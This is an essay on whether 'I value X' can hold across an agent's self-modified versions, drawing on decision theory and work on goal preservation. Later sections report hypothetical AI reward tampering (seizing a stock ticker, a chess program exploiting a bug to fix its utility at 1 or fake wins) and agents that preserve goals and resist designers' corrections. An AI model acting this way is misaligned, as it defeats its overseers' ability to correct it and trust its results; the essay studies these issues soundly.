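# Whether an Agent's Values Can Be Generalised Across All Its Self-Modified Versions

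## What it means to say that an agent has values

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what it believes about the world and what it wants. People are agents, and theorists also apply the word to organisations and some computer programs. Some agents can change themselves as well as their surroundings, and may change what they want. Such an agent has many possible later selves. It is an open question whether a sentence like "I value honesty" could hold for all of them, and what use the sentence would be to the agent if it could not.

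### Value, utility function, ontology, self-modification

A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, and it shows in how the agent ranks outcomes and chooses between them. Suppose a woman takes the bus across town every Sunday to see her sister. If her sister moves in next door and she stops taking the bus, she valued her sister's company and not the bus ride itself.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. If a diner prefers soup to salad and salad to going hungry, any three descending numbers can represent that ranking. The diner's preferences over gambles narrow the choice of numbers. Suppose the diner is indifferent between salad for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of soup and a 40% chance of going hungry. If soup scores 1 and going hungry scores 0, salad has to score 0.6, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 =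 0.6. The scores for soup and going hungry are arbitrary, as long as soup's is higher.

The general result goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who laid down four conditions on preferences. Roughly, the agent can compare any two options; its preferences do not run in circles; no outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could offset it; and mixing the same extra prospect into two gambles does not reverse the agent's preference between them. *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* describes the standard picture, in which an agent whose preferences satisfy all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising some function u. That is, it picks the action a for which the sum Σ p(o | a) × u(o) is largest, where p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this tradition treats preference as the basic notion,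 and theorists construct the function to reflect it. The agent therefore does not need to have the function's numbers in its head.

An ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. Sarah Constantin, who posts as srconstantin (2015), had trouble choosing one when she tried to build a program for medical diagnosis. She planned a network with a node for each disease, treatment and risk factor, and with link strengths taken from medical papers. The hard part was deciding what should count as a node. One study would tie a risk factor to heart attacks before the age of 50, and another would tie a different factor to the number of heart attacks over a lifetime. The two strengths are not comparable if "heart attack" is a single node, but if it is split into two, somebody has to say how they relate, and she thought it unlikely that any paper did. She considered the problem a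 general one, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the possible states of the world into outcomes, and which decision comes out best can depend on the division.

Even a very simple agent's values depend on its model of the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) considers a machine whose utility function is the number of paperclips in the world. The function cannot score anything unless the machine's model of the world includes paperclips, and according to the essay, researchers understand very poorly what it takes for a model to represent them.

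Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own workings, including its goals, its concepts or its way of deciding. A smoker who takes a drug that makes cigarettes taste foul modifies herself in this sense, and so does a program that rewrites its own source code. The agent that results from one or more such changes is a modified version of the original.

### Concepts as generalisations, values as a function over them

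Constantin's 2015 posts discuss ontology and then values. She took most of the ideas from *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology*, by the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, and added the quantitative reading herself. She calls her thoughts very speculative and says they come mostly from introspection, so this is a model for thinking about values rather than a finding about brains.

Constantin defines a concept as a generalisation, a collection of things that share some salient property and differ in irrelevant ones. For example, the concept "animal" includes dogs, snakes and fish. Concepts can also combine, as when a horse and a horn make a unicorn. She pictures concepts as a network in which lower nodes feed into higher ones.

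Values are then a function over this network. The agent feels some values directly, such as pleasure and pain, and has to build the rest. Being ill feels unpleasant, but preferring health to illness requires the concepts "ill" and "healthy", and valuing an aspirin requires predicting what it does to a headache.

In her main example, someone really enjoys playing with a cat. This raises the person's estimate of how much they like cats, which in turn raises their estimate for animals. Estimates also affect those below them in the network, so a person who likes kittens is more likely to like puppies.

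Constantin gives no figures for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the person starts at 0 on a scale of liking, and three things could raise her score for an afternoon with a cat: she likes animals in general, she likes cats in particular, or this one afternoon happened to go well. Suppose also that the three vary independently and follow bell curves of the same width. If the afternoon scores 3, she attributes 1 point to each. Her expected liking for animals in general rises to 1, and her expected liking for cats rises to 2, because it also includes the point specific to cats. She now expects to like puppies at 1, without having met any, because only her general liking for animals applies to them.

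This kind of inference does not cover everything. A lion is majestic behind a fence but terrifying on the near side of it, and Constantin thinks it would be horribly inefficient to keep a separate node for each position of the lion. Instead, a person values survival and predicts which situation is more likely to kill her. Constantin does not explain how a network would make such predictions.

Once the inferences are made, the agent evaluates a situation with a weighted sum, Σ fᵢ × Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is the value on concept i and fᵢ is how active that concept is in the situation. (Each Vᵢ may have several dimensions, such as beauty and health, and the total reduces to one number only if the agent has priorities among them.) A thing therefore counts for more when it is good at several levels of generality. Bringing soup to a sick friend is good, it is a case of generosity, and generosity is a case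 of virtue, so the soup counts three times. Constantin welcomes this because people do think better of what stays good across many cases, as prudent actions do over time and just actions do regardless of who does them to whom. But if the agent comes to value a further concept between soup and generosity, such as "kindness to the sick", the soup counts four times even though nothing about the soup or the friend has changed, a drawback Constantin does not discuss.

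On this account, values are relative to the agent's ontology. Two people disagree in values if one ranks something higher than the other does. If one of them has no concept of it at all, Constantin thinks they see the world in ways alien to each other and don't really disagree. An agent that changes its concepts may therefore change its values too.

### "I value X" as a generalisation about one's own choices

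Someone who says "I value cats" is talking about more than a single episode, as she would be if she said "I enjoyed playing with that cat". Her value also applies to cats she has not met and situations she has not been in. Other things being equal, she will look for a flat that allows pets, and she will mind when a neighbour's cat goes missing. If the concept of a cat generalises over cases, then a value placed on that concept does too, and it is natural to read "I value cats" as a generalisation about how the speaker chooses.

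Philosophers disagree about whether valuing something consists only in having certain dispositions. Marcel Jahn and Lukas Beck describe two views in *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (2023). On what they call the surface-account, valuing something is simply having the dispositions characteristic of valuing it, to a sufficient degree. An agent has a disposition if it will, or probably will, respond in a certain way when a certain condition holds. The responses include feelings and ways of deliberating as well as outward behaviour. On the layer-account, valuing something is having a mental state that represents it as valuable, and that state causes the dispositions.

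Jahn and Beck test the surface-account and the layer-account on the example of a man named Barak. For years he works at his relationship with Abby, shares her ups and downs, and gives weight to her needs in his decisions. Then he becomes severely depressed and almost all of this stops, yet he would still sincerely say that he values the relationship. The surface-account implies that he is wrong. A defender of the layer-account can take his sincerity as good evidence that the underlying state is still there. Jahn and Beck do not choose between the accounts, and they suspect that the choice depends on what people want to use the concept of valuing for.

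On the surface-account, "I value X" is exactly a generalisation about the agent's choices. It is only loosely one on the layer-account, which treats the value as an underlying state and the pattern of choice as evidence for it, so the pattern can lapse while the value remains. But attributing the value would explain nothing if the state had no connection to the agent's choices, since the state is supposed to produce the pattern in ordinary cases.

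Economists use a stricter variant of the surface-account. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes revealed preference theory as a way to infer preferences from observed choices and to determine when some preference relation or utility function could account for them. Sometimes none can. For example, if a diner orders soup when the menu offers soup and salad, but salad when it also offers pie, no ranking that puts one of the two strictly above the other fits both orders. A claim about what somebody prefers therefore has content, because some choices would refute it. But the refutation holds only under a fixed description of the options. Perhaps the diner took the pie as a sign of a bad cook, and the option she turned down the second time was soup from a bad cook. The meaning of a generalisation about choice thus depends again on ontology, because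 it depends on which options count as the same.

One reason an agent might want such a generalisation about itself is to make predictions. Jahn and Beck cite Daniel Dennett's view that we should credit agents with whatever beliefs and preferences best predict the general trends in their behaviour, and Eric Schwitzgebel's view that what matters about a belief is "how people will act when it matters". The same applies to oneself. A woman who knows that she values quiet can predict, without moving in, that she would come to hate the flat above the bar. People can also be wrong about themselves. Jahn and Beck give the example of a teacher who readily says that girls and boys can be equally good at mathematics but consistently overrates the boys in her class. Their example concerns belief, but it applies to values too.

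Planning uses the generalisation in much the same way, except that the agent acts on the forecast. An agent that can evaluate situations can compare actions it has never tried and take the one with the highest expected value. Constantin's swimmer is unpleasantly cold in the pool but values exercise, and she must weigh both against the hike she could have taken and the chance of rain. Without values on general concepts, she could judge only by the cold. Michael Bratman's theory, which Jahn and Beck also discuss, makes planning part of valuing. It holds that to value something is to desire it and to have a policy, which is general by nature, of treating that desire as a justifying reason when deliberating.

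When someone makes a promise, another person relies on it as a forecast of what they will do. Early in his decline, while he is still willing to work at things, Barak tells Abby that he values their partnership. Jahn and Beck use the scene to separate their two accounts, but it also shows the purpose of such an assurance. Abby already knows how Barak has been behaving and wants to know what to expect, so his words help her only if his valuing the partnership has some bearing on what he does next month.

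An agent's values can also be used to judge proposed changes to the agent itself. In *What's a good ontology?* (2015), Constantin asks whether you would take a pill that turned you into a sociopath. Afterwards you would be glad not to be bothered by concern for other people. In her system that gladness doesn't count, because the agent judges every proposed change by its current values, and you don't currently want to be a sociopath. When considering whether to add or drop a concept, the agent likewise uses its current concepts to model what it would do after the change, and its current values to rate the result. "I value X" has to mean more here than in the other uses. Abby is counting on Barak to stay roughly the same man, whereas the pill would change the values that the sentence describes.

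### Values that describe and values that specify

In *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, distinguishes two uses of talk about an agent's values. The first is description. Saying that an agent wants certain things is often the most concise way to summarise its behaviour or its inner workings. Someone who wants to help the agent can then push the world in the direction the agent is already pushing it. But even an excellent description may give no hint of how to make the agent push in a different direction.

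An agent's values should also help answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Benson-Tilsen lists several. What determined that the agent would have these values rather than others? Under what circumstances will it keep them, and might it rewrite itself until they no longer describe its behaviour? How could someone change its values in a chosen direction? How could someone change the process that produced the agent to give it different values? He calls values specifiable if they support answers to such questions.

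Benson-Tilsen's near-example of an agent with a clear component for its values is a machine with a utility function in a box. The machine searches for the action that it predicts will lead to the world the function scores highest. An engineer can make it bring about a different kind of world by replacing the function. Benson-Tilsen doubts that values are fully separate even in this machine, because the function can only score a world that is already understood, and gaining that understanding might itself have changed what the agent values. He adds that humans have no clear component that constitutes their values.

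Benson-Tilsen returned to the idea in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), where the aim is a highly capable mind whose ultimate effects its human operators can determine. Its values should let people specify the direction of those effects. He offers no finished definition of values, but bets that the present rough idea is a good starting point for finding better concepts. An everyday example shows why finding them may be hard. A man who likes blueberries reaches for some. To like them he has to know what they are, and he knows that from having looked at them and handled them. His visual system now picks them out faster than other people's would. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the value consists partly in all this machinery of reference, rather than sitting somewhere deep in the brain with the eyes and hands merely serving it, so nobody could reset the value by changing a single part.

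According to the argument about modified versions, "I value X" is useless to an agent unless some such generalisation holds for every version of it. This argument needs only part of the specifiable reading. It doesn't affect a claim that merely describes the present agent. If the agent seeks out X now and a later version ignores X, the description of the present agent was still true, just as a man who gives up chess at sixty may well have loved it at forty. The argument applies only when the agent wants to infer from "I value X" whether it will still value X after it rewrites itself.

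We can leave open how an agent could be steered from outside. An agent might know that its concern for X would survive every rewrite it could make to itself, without knowing how anyone could replace that concern. Knowing how to replace it also wouldn't settle whether it lasts. The engineer with the utility box can see which part to swap, but she still has to work out whether the machine's own search will one day find that "overwrite the box" is the highest-scoring action.

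## The argument from the missing generalisation

An agent that can rewrite itself could make almost any statement about its own values false. It could say today that it values a forest, then tomorrow delete that concern or its concept of a forest. One might conclude that the statement is useless to the agent even today. A search found no written source for this argument, though one may exist, so the version below is a reconstruction.

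Constantin's *What's a good ontology?* was the most likely source, because it moves from her account of values to what happens when an agent changes its concepts. But in that discussion the agent only judges such changes by its current values, as with the sociopath pill, and Constantin never suggests that the agent has no use for saying what it values.

### The four steps

1. When an agent says "I value X", it is making a generalisation about how it chooses.
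2. The generalisation is useful to the agent only if it holds for the versions the agent may become.
3. No generalisation with content holds for all of those versions.
4. So it is pointless for the agent to say "I value X", even to itself.

If a value is an underlying mental state that normally produces a pattern of choice, as it is on the layer-account, then step 1 is only roughly right. But revising step 1 wouldn't defeat the argument, because a self-modifying agent could delete the underlying state too.

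Step 3 would be false without the words "with content". Every version of an agent values whatever it values, and every version either values forests or doesn't. Nobody can learn anything about an agent from statements like these. A statement has content only if some possible agent would make it false. "Every version of me pursues what it thinks best" also lacks content if "what it thinks best" just means whatever it pursues. A robust generalisation is a statement about what an agent values that has content and is true of every version in a stated domain, meaning the set of versions the speaker has in mind.

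The argument also depends on whether the generalisation has to be true of every version or only of most. People often rely on generalisations that have exceptions, such as "the 8.15 is on time". If "I value the forest" were true of nine in ten of the versions an agent might become, the agent could still find it very useful. So a defender of the argument has to show more than that there are exceptions.

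### A forest owner with three switches

Suppose an agent owns an ancient wood, and a developer offers to buy it for cash. The agent can change three things about itself, and each has two settings:

- Its care for the forest is high or low. Each year that the wood stands is worth 10 points to the agent if its care is high, and 2 points if it is low.
- Its patience is high or low. With high patience it counts the next twenty years, and with low patience only the next four.
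- Its concept of a forest is broad or narrow. The broad concept covers any land under trees, and the narrow one covers only woodland that nobody planted.

The cash is worth 30 points to every version. Three two-way switches give eight versions. With high care and high patience, the agent values the wood at 10 × 20 = 200 points and keeps it. If only one of the two is low, the wood is worth 40 points (10 × 4 or 2 × 20), so the agent still keeps it. If both are low, the wood is worth 2 × 4 = 8 points, and the agent sells. The definition of a forest makes no difference here, because an ancient wood is a forest on either definition. "It chooses the forest over the cash" is true of six of the eight versions, so an agent that considered all eight equally likely would give it a probability of three in four.

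The concept does make a difference if the developer wants a pine plantation instead. Versions with the narrow concept don't count the plantation as a forest, so they sell it, and only three of the eight versions keep it. Yet six of the eight could still truthfully say "I choose forests over cash", because three of those six no longer include the plantation in what they call a "forest". The sentence can stay true after the agent has sold something the original version meant to protect.

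Adding a fourth switch that reverses every choice, as a stray minus sign in front of the agent's utility function would, gives sixteen versions. Six of the eight unreversed versions keep the ancient wood, as before. Of the eight reversed versions, only the two that would otherwise have sold it keep it. The generalisation is therefore true of 6 + 2 = 8 of the sixteen versions, or half.

The same result holds for any choice between two options, provided no version is indifferent. If k of n versions choose one option, reversing all n gives another n − k versions that choose it, so the total is k + (n − k) = n out of 2n. Whether one or seven of the original eight versions kept the wood, the total would be eight out of sixteen. A statement can also cover several choices. For example, "I value forests" might mean that the agent keeps its own wood and also turns down a job clearing the wood next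 door. No version and its reversed twin can both fit that description, so it is true of at most half of the versions.

With the reversal switch, then, a claim about which of two things the agent will choose isn't even true of most versions. But this assumes that every version counts equally, which is hard to justify. The agent may think it is far less likely to reverse all its choices than to lose some patience. The count also depends on how we divide up the versions. If we use only the first three switches but give care four settings, high and three shades of low that all lead to the same choices, there are sixteen versions, of which six sell the wood and ten keep it. The share that keeps it drops from 75% to 62.5%, although the agent has gained no new way of behaving.

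Some generalisations also stay true when preferences are reversed. If a version prefers the wood to a lake, the lake to the cash, and the wood to the cash, its reversed twin prefers the cash to the lake, the lake to the wood, and the cash to the wood. Neither version has circular preferences, and the same is true of all sixteen versions. This generalisation has content, since some possible agents do have circular preferences, but it doesn't help the neighbours predict whether the agent will keep the wood.

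### An agent that refuses some changes

So far the agent has had no say in which versions come about. Suppose instead that it starts with high care, high patience, the broad concept and no reversal, changes one switch at a time, and refuses any change that would make it choose the cash. It can then lower its care or its patience but not both, and it can change its concept at any point. It can reach six versions, including the original, and all six keep the wood. Two more of the sixteen would also keep it, the reversed versions with low care and low patience, but the agent can't reach them without first becoming a version that chooses the cash.

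The generalisation now holds throughout the domain, but only because the refusal rule contains it. The opposite rule would make the opposite generalisation hold just as well. An agent might start with low care and low patience, and refuse any change after which it would keep the wood. It would reach two versions, which differ only in their concept of a forest. Both sell, so "It chooses the cash over the forest" is true throughout that domain.

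The generalisation is still informative. Knowing that a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees helps you decide what to wear. Likewise, an agent that follows the refusal rule can predict that it will keep the wood. But it can't cite that prediction as evidence that its values would have lasted without the rule.

The rule also protects less than it seems to. Suppose the developer makes a new offer worth 100 points. Of the six versions, only the two with both high care and high patience would turn it down, since the other four value the wood at 40. The agent could therefore have given up four-fifths of its care for the forest without breaking its rule, which covers only the original offer.

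Or suppose there is a fifth switch, which turns the refusal rule itself on or off. An agent doesn't choose the cash just by turning off the rule, so the rule permits the change. The agent can then make any other change, so it can reach all 32 versions, half of which sell. To prevent this, the agent would have to consider what a version without the rule might go on to do. The proofs that certain agents preserve their goals rely on the agents looking ahead in this way.

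Constantin similarly restricts her agents. They can modify themselves only along paths where later states and values are "backwards-compatible" with earlier ones. They judge a change by all their current values rather than by a rule about one sale, so they would object to losing most of their care for the forest if they foresaw the larger offer. But Constantin doesn't specify how much has to stay the same for a change to count as compatible.

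### Which versions count

Whether there is a robust generalisation therefore depends on which versions it must cover. If it must cover every conceivable version, step 3 is true by definition. A statement has content only if some possible agent would make it false, and with no limit on rewriting, that agent is one of the versions. But this isn't much of a reason to stop talking about values. Engineers could rebuild a bridge to make any statement with content about it false, and drivers would still want to know how much weight the bridge can carry.

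Reachable versions are those that the agent can produce from where it is now. Even an agent with unlimited power to modify itself can't reach every conceivable version. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models such an agent. The agent follows a policy, a rule that fixes what it does after any history of actions and observations, and it can change this policy by choosing the name of another. It can therefore adopt only policies that have names, and there can't be enough names for every policy.

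To see why, suppose every policy had a name. The names the agent chose would become part of its history, so there would be at least as many possible histories as policies. But a policy specifies a response to every history, so even with only two possible responses, N histories allow 2^N policies. Three histories, for example, allow eight. Since 2^N is greater than N even when N is infinite, there would be more policies than histories, which contradicts the previous count.

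This result doesn't save "I value the forest", because a version that sells the wood may well have a name. But it means a defender of step 3 can't simply assume that an agent can become whatever we can conceive of. For example, if the forest owner can't flip the reversal switch, the generalisation is true of six reachable versions out of eight rather than eight out of sixteen.

An agent will usually choose to become even fewer of these versions. Our forest owner might change its concept of a forest once and leave everything else alone. It would then only ever be two of the sixteen versions, both of which keep the forest. If it instead chose to give up its care and then its patience, it would end as a version that sells the forest.

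An agent endorses a change if it approves of the change by the standards it has beforehand. Endorsing a change is different from choosing it. An agent may choose a change under threat that it doesn't endorse, and a smoker may endorse losing her taste for cigarettes without having any way to lose it.

A robust generalisation is much easier to find if the domain includes only endorsed versions, but this restriction may prevent any important change. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out a dilemma about people who try to give themselves new values. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, these people are only working out the implications of who they already were. If the new values contradict the old ones or are unrelated to them, the change doesn't seem to be their own work. Callard is asking whether people can create themselves, not whether they can usefully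 say what they value, but a similar worry applies to the forest owner. If it endorses only versions that care about the forest as much as it does now, "I value the forest" will be true of all of them, but the agent will have ruled out changing its mind about forests.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching domains between steps. Step 2 is plausible for versions the agent has a real chance of becoming, since it has to plan for those, but step 3 is certain only if the domain includes every conceivable version. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to use one domain throughout, and the best choice is the one that makes step 2 plausible. The defender then has to show that "I value X" is false of enough of those versions. Whether it is depends on the agent and can't follow from the definition of content.

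### Stable parts and pills

Two participants in an online discussion of human values disagreed about a very similar question. One thought that human values seem stable only because humans are so limited, and that what we call our values are the parts of us that are stable within those limits. If people could modify themselves arbitrarily and become much more intelligent, this participant argued, different parts of them would be stable, and these probably wouldn't include much of what people value now.

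The other participant replied by imagining someone who could choose among pills that change a person's values, and who could somehow understand what each would do. One pill makes people want paperclips and another makes them approve of killing. The participant asked whether this person would really choose a pill that left their new values almost completely at odds with their old ones.

The two of them were considering different sets of changes. Arbitrary self-modification includes anything people could turn themselves into, whereas the pill question concerns only what a person would choose with full understanding. Both could be right, because most people would refuse the killing pill, but anyone who swallowed it by mistake would end up approving of killing. The pill question also assumes that the person understands the consequences of each pill, which becomes less realistic as the changes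 get bigger.

The participant who had raised arbitrary self-modification conceded that it was the wrong angle and offered a different case. An AI runs a company, and its reward depends on the share price shown on a stock ticker. While the AI is weak, it makes the company more valuable. When it becomes powerful enough, it takes over the ticker. Nobody has altered its reward function, and it has only gained the ability to raise the number on the ticker without making the company more valuable. The participant compared this to contraception. People once seemed to value having children and enjoying sex together, and then they gained a way to have sex without having children. A survey taken beforehand on whether contraception would preserve their true values would have had very mixed results.

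The participant who had asked about the pills didn't accept the comparison. On this view, a trained agent doesn't aim at reward, and human desires probably result from past learning rather than from attempts to obtain a reward.

If something like the ticker case is possible, it is a bigger problem for self-attribution than the pills are. An agent that refuses every pill may still gain new abilities, and a generalisation about its choices can then fail because it has new options. None of the forest owner's switches gave it a new option. Constantin has a related worry that changing organisations or computer programs to make them more powerful or effective may also give them goals that the present planners would find horrifying. An agent could therefore endorse a change for efficiency and lose a value that it never considered.

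The participant who had raised arbitrary self-modification and the ticker case also suggested that people decide in hindsight which of their earlier values were the true ones. This would make robust generalisations too easy to find. If every later version can call whatever values it has kept its true values, then "my true values have lasted" can never be false, so it has no content. An agent can avoid this by specifying beforehand what would count as losing the value. The forest owner, for example, could specify that selling the wood for 30 points would count as no longer valuing it.

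### What the agent loses if there is no such generalisation

Suppose the defender shows that "I value the forest" is false of many versions that the agent may well become. The statement may still have a point, because the agent could use it to predict its own choices, make plans, reassure others, and judge proposed changes to itself. Not all of these uses require the statement to be true of later versions.

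To judge a change to itself, an agent needs only its present version to hold the value. When the forest owner considers giving up both care and patience, it needs to know that it values the wood now and that the resulting version would sell the wood. It helps the agent that the generalisation is false of some versions. If every version kept the wood, the agent would have no reason to consider the wood when choosing between them.

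A value can even give an agent a reason to remove that value from itself. Suppose the forest owner could earn enough as a trader to buy ten more woods, but would trade well only if it cared solely about money. It signs a binding contract that sends its future profits to a forest trust, then rewrites itself to care only about money. It makes this change because it values forests, and if the contract holds, there will be more forest as a result.

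Much planning covers only this afternoon or next week, and an agent can do it well if it isn't about to change in a relevant way. Longer plans are harder because they can depend on what later versions of the agent do. An agent that plants oaks, for example, needs its later versions to leave them standing for a century. If it expects to lose interest in trees, it can give the land to a trust while it still cares about them. But it couldn't see any reason to do so unless it knew what it valued.

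Prediction suffers mainly over long periods, and even then the loss is gradual. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of turning into a version that sells the wood, and that it never changes back. The chance that it still keeps the wood is 95% after one year, about 51% after thirteen years (0.95^13) and about 49% after fourteen. If the risk were 5% a day, the chance would fall below half in fourteen days. How far ahead the agent can predict therefore depends on how likely such a change is. The mere possibility of a change does not rule out prediction, just as a hospital can plan next month's rota even though any of its nurses could resign.

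The missing generalisation weakens assurances as well as long-range predictions, because people who rely on assurances usually want to know about the future. A neighbour who builds a house for its view of the agent's forest cares what whichever version of the agent owns the forest in thirty years will value. The agent could offer her a contract or promise not to make certain changes to itself, but then she would be relying on the contract or the promise. The statement "I value the forest" would reassure her only about the near future.

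A defender might reply that if an agent can rewrite itself at any moment, even the next minute is as hard to predict as the distant future. This is a fair point about an agent that makes drastic changes very often, since it couldn't rely on its short-range predictions and plans either. But it could still use its current values to judge the next change. It would then probably reject most drastic changes, and its predictions would become reliable again.

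### Four responses

One response is that a robust generalisation exists, because a rational agent would refuse to change its values. Another is to generalise about only some versions, such as those the agent endorses or those that still count as the same agent. A third is to generalise about how the agent's values change. In Benson-Tilsen's example, people who value parliamentary government want a parliament to settle new questions, but they have not fixed the answers in advance. A fourth response is that a statement of an agent's values can be true and useful without generalising across its versions.

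## The view that a rational agent keeps its values

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this argument with a machine that cares only about paperclips and is considering whether to care about thumbtacks instead. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be a machine that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.) Because the paperclip machine hasn't changed yet, it can only judge the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. A machine that wants thumbtacks will probably make fewer paperclips, so the paperclip machine keeps its current goal.

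If Omohundro was right, "I value paperclips" is true of every version that this machine would choose to become, and it is a substantive claim because many possible machines don't value paperclips. The forest owner also kept its wood in every version it could reach, but only because we had given it a rule against certain changes. Omohundro's agent needs no such rule. It refuses to change its goal because it cares about paperclips and can foresee what a machine with a different goal would do.

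### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this claim. After any history of actions and observations, his agent's policy selects an action and also selects the policy for the next step. The value of a policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

Here u is the utility function, and a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π selects. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes each step count for less than the one before. The last term averages over what the agent might observe after acting. The optimal policy, π*, always selects the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

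Hibbard showed that π* always selects itself as the next policy. At every point, π* selects the most valuable pair of action and next policy. A different policy could do strictly better at some point only if it selected a more valuable pair than π* does after at least one possible observation, so no such policy exists.

The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. But his result depends heavily on that assumption. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that Hibbard has shown only that one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Other policies that do modify themselves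 might score equally well. They add that his result also holds for an agent that doesn't realise its modifications will affect its later choices. Such an agent sees neither gain nor harm in changing its policy, so only the strict-improvement rule stops it.

### Three ways to evaluate a change of goals

Everitt and colleagues drop the strict-improvement rule. At each step t, their agent chooses an action and the utility function, u_{t+1}, that it will have at the next step, which can be its current one or any other. The environment then produces a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. A utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, and future scores are discounted by γ, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly, and the results are nearly the same.

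How an agent in this position evaluates its options depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and whose choices it expects to shape that future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, each of which picks the option with the highest value Q. In the formulas, h_k is the history up to step k, and the sums start at the present step t.

- Hedonistic: Q = E_present[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_{k+1}(h_k) ]
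- Ignorant: Q = E_present[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]
- Realistic: Q = E_actual[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

E_present averages over futures in which the present policy keeps making all the choices. E_actual averages over futures in which each later version makes its own choices, as will really happen.

The hedonistic agent scores each step with whatever utility function it will have adopted by then. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every situation a score of 1, which guarantees the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program rewarded for winning. It finds a bug in the text interface that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and uses the command to set its utility to 1 permanently. It then has no reason to play well. They think that, at worst, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and could be hard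 to stop.

The ignorant agent evaluates the future with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It is therefore indifferent to every self-modification, and might damage its own circuits without expecting its behaviour to change.

The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects each later version to act on that version's own goals. It foresees that setting its utility to a constant 1 would produce a successor that doesn't care about winning at chess, so it gives that future a low score.

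### A two-day example

Suppose an agent looks after a wood for two days. Its present utility function gives a day of tending the wood a score of 0.8 and a day of idling 0.2. On the first day the agent tends the wood and can also switch to a function that gives everything a score of 1. If it switches, it will have no reason to work on the second day, so assume it idles. The discount factor is 0.9.

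| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98 | Keeps its goal |

If the ignorant agent happens to switch, it gets 0.98 by its original standard, although it expected 1.52. The hedonistic agent also gets 0.98 by that standard but no longer uses it.

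If the switched version would have tended the wood anyway, perhaps out of habit, the realistic agent would value both options at 1.52 and might well switch, with no effect on the wood. The realistic agent avoids only changes that lead to worse choices by its present standard.

### What the theorem on realistic agents covers

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, u₁, then every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by u₁. The proof starts with today's version of the agent, which chooses optimally by u₁ and whose choices include which policy will run tomorrow. If tomorrow's policy would choose less than optimally by u₁ after some percept, today's version could have done better by choosing the original policy instead, because every percept has some chance of occurring. So today's version would not have chosen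 that successor. The same reasoning applies on every later day.

This gives the defender of stable values a robust generalisation, but it covers only the versions the agent would choose to become. The agent in the model could adopt any utility function, including one that reverses every choice. The theorem implies only that a realistic agent won't choose such versions if they would behave worse as measured by u₁. They remain possible, and they need not be friendly to the wood. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of the agent's utility function, the theorem would no longer apply.

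Even for the chosen versions, the theorem covers only situations that can arise from the agent's actual choices. A later version might be disposed to act terribly after some action that no version will ever take. If the agent never lets the developer survey the wood, its successor could be willing to sell after a survey without violating the theorem. "It keeps the wood" would then be true of everything the agent does, but not of everything it is disposed to do. This difference matters on the surface-account, where valuing something consists in having the right dispositions.

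The theorem also does not guarantee that later versions have the same utility function, since a different one could lead to equally good choices. On the layer-account, the agent could then lose the underlying value while still behaving as well as before.

The theorem also doesn't cover the AI that takes over the stock ticker. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess program might rewrite the chessboard software to report wins that never happened. The program would then keep its utility function but change the percepts that the function scores. They proved only that it won't alter the function.

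They also list ways the stability they proved could be unwelcome. If the designers made a mistake in u₁ and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. The agent may also stop exploring its surroundings if exploration lowers the utility it expects.

### When it pays to change goals

Both proofs assume that nobody reacts to what the agent wants. Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's modifications affect what it will observe only through its own later actions. Without these assumptions, an agent can sometimes serve its current goals by changing them.

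In 2008, Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the view that a rational agent keeps its values. In one, which Miller and colleagues quote, an agent might add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and then reveal the change to an opponent, who might be afraid to attack. An agent might also care directly about the form of its utility function, or the function might take up so much storage that a smaller one would be worth having.

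Miller and colleagues think that most cases in which a rational agent changes its utility function will meet three conditions: the agent expects the change to do better by its old function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. They argue that the first condition can hold because the change can itself be part of the behaviour that does better by the old function. This answers the objection that the agent could adopt the better behaviour and keep its function. In their example, a villain with a device that reads utility functions threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts a different function. Since he can read the function, the agent can't satisfy him by changing only its other behaviour.

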